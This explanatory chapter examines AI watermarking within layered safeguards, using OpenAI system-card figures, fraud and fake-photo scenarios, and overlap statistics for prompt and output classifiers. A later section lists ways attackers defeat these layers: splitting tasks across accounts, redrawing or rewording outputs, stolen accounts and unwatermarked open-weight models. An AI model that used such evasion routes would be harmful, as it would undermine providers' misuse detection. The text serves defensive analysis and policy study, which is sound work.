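A law can require a provider to watermark a picture, but someone still has to check for the watermark and act on the result. How much a watermark helps therefore depends on the other safeguards around the model and on what the user does with the output.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose again that someone asks ChatGPT for a lifelike picture of a flooded high street and posts it as news. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes how the company checks such requests. The three content checks below follow that card, and the other steps are typical of a hosted service.

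1. *Account check.* The service confirms that the user has a valid account that staff haven't suspended.
2. *Prompt check.* A safety classifier reads the request. A flooded street breaks no rule, so the request passes.
3. *Input check.* A second safety model examines everything that is about to go to the image generator, including any photograph the user has uploaded.
4. *Generation.* The image model makes the picture.
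5. *Output check.* The second safety model looks at the finished picture and can still block it.
6. *Watermark.* An encoder adds SynthID to the pixels.
7. *Signed metadata.* The software signs a record of the picture's origin. It has to do this after adding the watermark, because any later change to the pixels would break the hash.
8. *Log entry.* The provider stores the picture or its fingerprint, along with the account and the time.
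9. *Release.* The user receives the file, and the provider can no longer block it.
10. *Later detection.* A doubtful reader uploads a screenshot to OpenAI's public tool, which finds the watermark.
11. *Report.* The reader tells OpenAI that the picture is circulating as news.
12. *Action.* Staff search the log, find the account and look at what else it has requested. They may suspend it, or leave it alone if somebody else took a harmless picture and added the false caption.

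For the next version of the model, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes an added check that evaluates uploaded pictures and prompts together. A photograph of a politician at a desk and the request "put some cash in the envelope" are each harmless alone but may be harmful in combination.

The software watermarks text word by word, so the output classifier reads text that is already watermarked. This does not affect the verdict, because the classifier judges what the text means.

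The table shows what each layer contributes.

| Layer | When it acts | Question it answers | Who can read the result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Before the request | May this person use the service? | Provider | Stolen or newly opened accounts |
| Prompt classifier | Before generation | Is the request harmful? | Provider | Innocent wording |
| Output classifier | Before release | Is the output harmful? | Provider | The harm depends on how people use the output |
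| Watermark | When someone checks the content | Did this provider's system help make it? | Anyone with access to the detector | Editing, short text, or nobody checks |
| Signed metadata | When someone checks the file | What has the signer stated about its history? | Anyone with the original file | Screenshots and platforms remove it |
| Output log and account record | After a complaint or an alarm | Which account received this? | Provider, and courts or police with legal access | Deleted records, reworded text |
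| Account review | Over days or weeks | Does this account show a pattern of misuse? | Provider | Use spread over many accounts |
| Forensic detector | When someone checks the content | Does this look AI-made? | Anyone with access to the detector | Unfamiliar generators, false alarms |

### A fabricated news photograph

The classifiers let the flood picture through, and stricter rules wouldn't solve the problem, because film-makers and emergency planners have good reasons to want such pictures. The harm comes from the false caption, which the user adds later.

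Classifiers do better when the deception is evident from the picture itself. When OpenAI tested one of its two Images 2.5 models with prompts designed to produce forbidden political pictures, only 0.35% of the prompts resulted in such a picture getting through. But this figure counts only pictures that break OpenAI's rules, so the flooded street would count as a safe output.

A watermark suits this case because the deception works only if people see the picture, and anyone who sees it can check it. The watermark also helps the provider find the few deceptive pictures among all those it generates. The Next Web reports OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images a week. If one in a million became a false news item, there would be about 3,000 a week, and OpenAI might not be able to tell them from other pictures of floods in its records. People who see a picture in circulation can tell that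 it is suspicious, and the watermark then shows them which company's log to ask about.

Thousands of people may see the picture before a fact-checker tests it, and platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' 2026 sample.

### A fraud campaign in text

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite message telling customers that they must pay a small delivery fee to receive a parcel. The fraudster then sends it to 100,000 people with a link to a fake payment page. Real delivery firms send similar messages, so a prompt classifier has little basis for blocking the request.

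The watermark is weak here. If 60% of the tokens in a 60-token message are green, where half would be green by chance, the average z is about 1.5, far below a threshold of 4. The recipients are also unlikely to have access to a detector. Even a clear positive result wouldn't reveal the fraud, because honest firms also use chatbots to write to their customers.

Phan and colleagues distinguish between testing one item and testing a collection, where weak signals can add up to strong evidence. If a phone company gathered 50 differently worded messages from the campaign, their 3,000 tokens together would give a z of about 11 on average. But if the fraudster generated one message and copied it 100,000 times, the copies would add no evidence, and z would stay at 1.5.

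*Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) suggests that watermarks could help filter or slow automated activity in high-volume settings such as spam and content farms. A spam filter could reasonably treat a watermark as one sign of spam, alongside others such as a new sender address or a link to a recently registered website. Blocking every watermarked message would also block honest delivery firms that use AI to write their messages.

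Misuse is easier to spot in an account's history than in a single request. For example, someone might request 50 versions of the parcel message, then 50 of a message posing as one from a bank, then translations into twelve languages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks and safeguards, includes monitoring of user interactions among the measures that help developers cut off malicious users, but warns that some misuse is hard to detect this way. If a victim forwards one of the messages to the provider whose system generated it, staff can search the log for it and may find the account before the fraudster starts the next campaign.

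Phone fraud is similar. In one study cited in the report, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. A watermark in the audio does little to protect someone who has no detector running during the call.

### Dangerous instructions used in private

Even a strong watermark would not help stop a user who wants instructions for making a toxin and plans to follow them alone at home, because the only reader already knows that the text came from a chatbot. Signed metadata would not help either. After an arrest, a watermark might link a printed page to a provider, but the police would often have more direct evidence, such as the conversation on the suspect's phone.

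OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of Images 2.0 act before dangerous instructions reach the user or soon afterwards, and they don't use the watermark. OpenAI had a bioweapons expert examine pictures from the model, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances. The expert judged some accurate enough to be potentially helpful, so OpenAI applies the safeguards it would use for a model with high biological capability. A safety model checks every input and output against a policy on biological risks, and automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse in past conversations. OpenAI suspends accounts in some cases of repeated misuse.

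For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted tests for language models by having the image model draw its reasoning and final answer as a picture. The results were below OpenAI's threshold for high biological capability, but the company kept the safeguards as a precaution.

Even account review may come too late. Suspending a user a week later prevents further questions but doesn't take back the instructions.

### The argument for several layers

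Using several overlapping safeguards is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. It also compares the approach to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective alone.

Watermarks, classifiers and logs each miss some cases. The argument for using them together is that they miss different cases, so together they miss fewer. Whether they do miss different cases is less certain, and the size of the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap.

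Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful requests. The share that gets past both is

20% × (the share of the first classifier's misses that the second also misses).

Suppose two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, the second misses 20% of what the first missed, so 4% of harmful requests get past both. If they fail on exactly the same requests, 20% still get through because the second catches nothing the first missed.

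### How independent two real layers were

OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 make it possible to test this. The company gave the model prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and let it generate them. An automated grader decided which pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of these the prompt check and the image check would each have caught. It tested the instant mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it generates the image.

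| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pictures in the test | 685 | 464 |
| Pictures the prompt check missed | 156 | 242 |
| Pictures the image check missed | 87 | 107 |
| Pictures both would miss if they failed independently | about 20 | about 56 |
| Pictures both actually missed | 27 | 58 |

The two checks' failures were close to independent. If the failures had overlapped as much as possible, both checks would have missed 87 pictures in instant mode and 107 in thinking mode. The overlap is probably small because one check judges the wording and the other judges the picture. Someone can describe a forbidden scene in innocent words, but the picture still shows it.

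This is good evidence for layering, with two reservations. If the grader and both checks miss the same kind of forbidden picture, those pictures don't appear in the table at all. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. In instant mode, 27 of 3,112 generated pictures (about 0.87%) were forbidden and got past both checks. If each attempt had that chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. Account review helps here because dozens of blocked requests from one account are a warning sign, even if every block worked.

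The calculation also doesn't apply directly to watermarks, because a classifier and a watermark do different things. Suppose classifiers stop 900 of 1,000 attempts to make a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe, and people later find the watermark in 63 of the 100 pictures that get through. The system prevented 90% of the fakes and helped people recognise another 6.3% that were already public, so it would be misleading to say that it caught 96.3%.

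### What extra alarms cost

Adding a layer also adds its mistakes. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and the provider blocks any request that either one flags, it wrongly blocks about 2% of harmless requests. At 3 billion pictures a week, an extra check with a false positive rate of 0.1% could block about 3 million harmless ones.

The provider could instead act only when both classifiers flag a request. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the share of harmless requests it blocks would fall to 0.01%. But if each classifier misses 20% of harmful requests, the provider would miss 36% of them.

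Phan and colleagues point out that an internal flag, a public label, enforcement against a user and a legal accusation each need a different standard of evidence. A provider can reasonably have staff review an account when any one layer (watermark, classifier or log) raises an alarm. Before closing the account, it should have evidence from at least two layers that fail for different reasons, such as a watermark in the circulating picture and a matching log entry.

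### Failures that several layers share

The most serious failure that watermarks, classifiers and logs share occurs when a user switches to an open-weight model that adds no watermark. The user then needs no account, no classifier checks the prompt, and no provider signs or stores the output. Anyone investigating the output can use only forensic detectors and ordinary detective work.

If three layers each miss 20% of cases independently, together they miss 0.8%. If 10% of offenders use a local model that avoids all three, the total miss rate rises to about 10.7%, and a fourth layer of the same quality would reduce it only to about 10.1%. Once a provider's own safeguards are good, improving them further has little effect on the total unless they also cover people who use other models.

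According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. The report therefore also recommends controls outside the AI system, for example on the chemicals needed for a biological attack. A supplier that checks who is buying a dangerous reagent can stop a poisoner no matter which model wrote the instructions.

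Other failures affect only some of the layers:

- *Splitting a task into harmless pieces.* The prompt and output classifiers may each see nothing wrong with any single question. A review of the whole account might notice, unless the user spreads the questions over several accounts.
- *Redrawing a picture with another AI model.* This removes the signed metadata and can destroy the watermark and change the fingerprint. Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to defeat all three methods even in their best versions.
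- *Rewording a text thoroughly.* The watermark disappears, and a log search becomes less reliable.
- *Using a stolen account.* The account check passes, and the log later leads to the victim of the theft.

When a provider adds a layer, it should ask which attacks would defeat both the new layer and the existing ones. A second image watermark may survive some edits that destroy the first, but it doesn't help with local models. A better watermark detector doesn't help with private misuse.

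### Where system cards and safety reports place watermarks

OpenAI's system cards treat watermarks separately from the measures that block harmful content. The Images 2.0 card covers the checks on prompts, inputs and outputs under "Safety stack", and covers the watermark and signed metadata in a later section on image provenance. The Images 2.5 card has the same structure. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of system cards, lists safeguards and image provenance as separate topics in the Images 2.6 card.

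The Images 2.0 and 2.5 cards include test results for the blocking system but no detection rate for the watermark. A reader can estimate how often a forbidden picture gets through, but not how often a marked picture could still be identified by its watermark after a week on social media.

*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a report by the US standards institute NIST, classes watermarks and metadata as "provenance data tracking". It treats detection as a separate category, which includes reading such marks and looking for other signs of AI. NIST concludes that no technique is a comprehensive solution on its own, and suggests defence in depth for high-risk uses such as election security. *AI Watermarking* (2026), which compares policy documents with what the technology can do, found standards and recommendations for implementing these techniques only in NIST's report.

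NIST has a separate chapter on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who haven't consented. It covers six kinds of measures: provenance tracking, filtering training data, filtering inputs, filtering outputs, storing hashes of confirmed abuse images to find copies, and testing the system for weaknesses. Preventing these images takes priority over marking them, because it helps victims far more.

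The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides technical safeguards into those that make the model safer, those that monitor and control its use (such as content filters and user monitoring), and those that help people monitor the wider AI ecosystem (such as watermarks and metadata). The report calls watermarks and output logs promising but imperfect.

### Whether a watermark is a safety measure

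This classification supports an objection to relying on watermarks for safety. A watermark discloses where content came from, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making or using that content. Sometimes disclosure doesn't reduce the harm either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that child sexual abuse material is harmful even when everyone knows AI generated it.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) adds that watermarks could make policymakers complacent. A watermarking rule takes little effort and looks like a response, but it does not settle the harder question of how to regulate the content itself.

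Defenders of watermarks can reply that people may hesitate to make a deceptive picture if others can trace it. This is plausible for a pupil who wants to embarrass a teacher using whichever app is on their phone, but less so for an organised group, because users can switch to a competitor that adds no mark, as Phan and colleagues note. Direct evidence is scarce. Young and colleagues report, without figures, an internal Microsoft analysis of how far provenance methods would deter attackers and help platforms moderate content. The expected benefits varied with the type of risk and were low for some types whichever method was used, though combining methods might increase them.

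Susser and colleagues argue that a watermark can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone, because removing it from everything a large operation produces takes work, though removing it from one picture may be easy. They also expect people to remove marks more often when platforms use them to ban content than when researchers use them only for measurement. A platform that automatically deleted all marked pictures would therefore weaken its own evidence, and would punish people who had labelled their AI pictures honestly.

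The case for using watermarks is stronger in investigations. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that watermarks and similar tools can help researchers "identify sources when harms occur". But a watermark identifies only the company whose system produced the output, so the rest of the investigation depends on that company's records.

The remaining argument for watermarks is that they help the public know what to trust, but the evidence for this is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, which still left nearly four in five unrecognised. NIST also warns that transparency can create a false sense of trust, for instance when someone presents a picture with a genuine record of its origin out of context.

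Susser and colleagues think watermarks are better for measuring how much AI content a platform or university has than for judging single items. They compare this to testing wastewater for a disease, which shows how far it has spread in a town without diagnosing anyone. A university that found AI text in a large share of its students' essays could change how it sets assignments. But a rise in the measured share could mean only that more providers had started watermarking their outputs.

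The objection is right about the toxin and about abuse images, where knowing the origin doesn't reduce the harm. It is much weaker for the flood picture, which does harm only while people believe it is a photograph. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release can therefore count a watermark as partial protection against deception, but should not count it as protection against private misuse.
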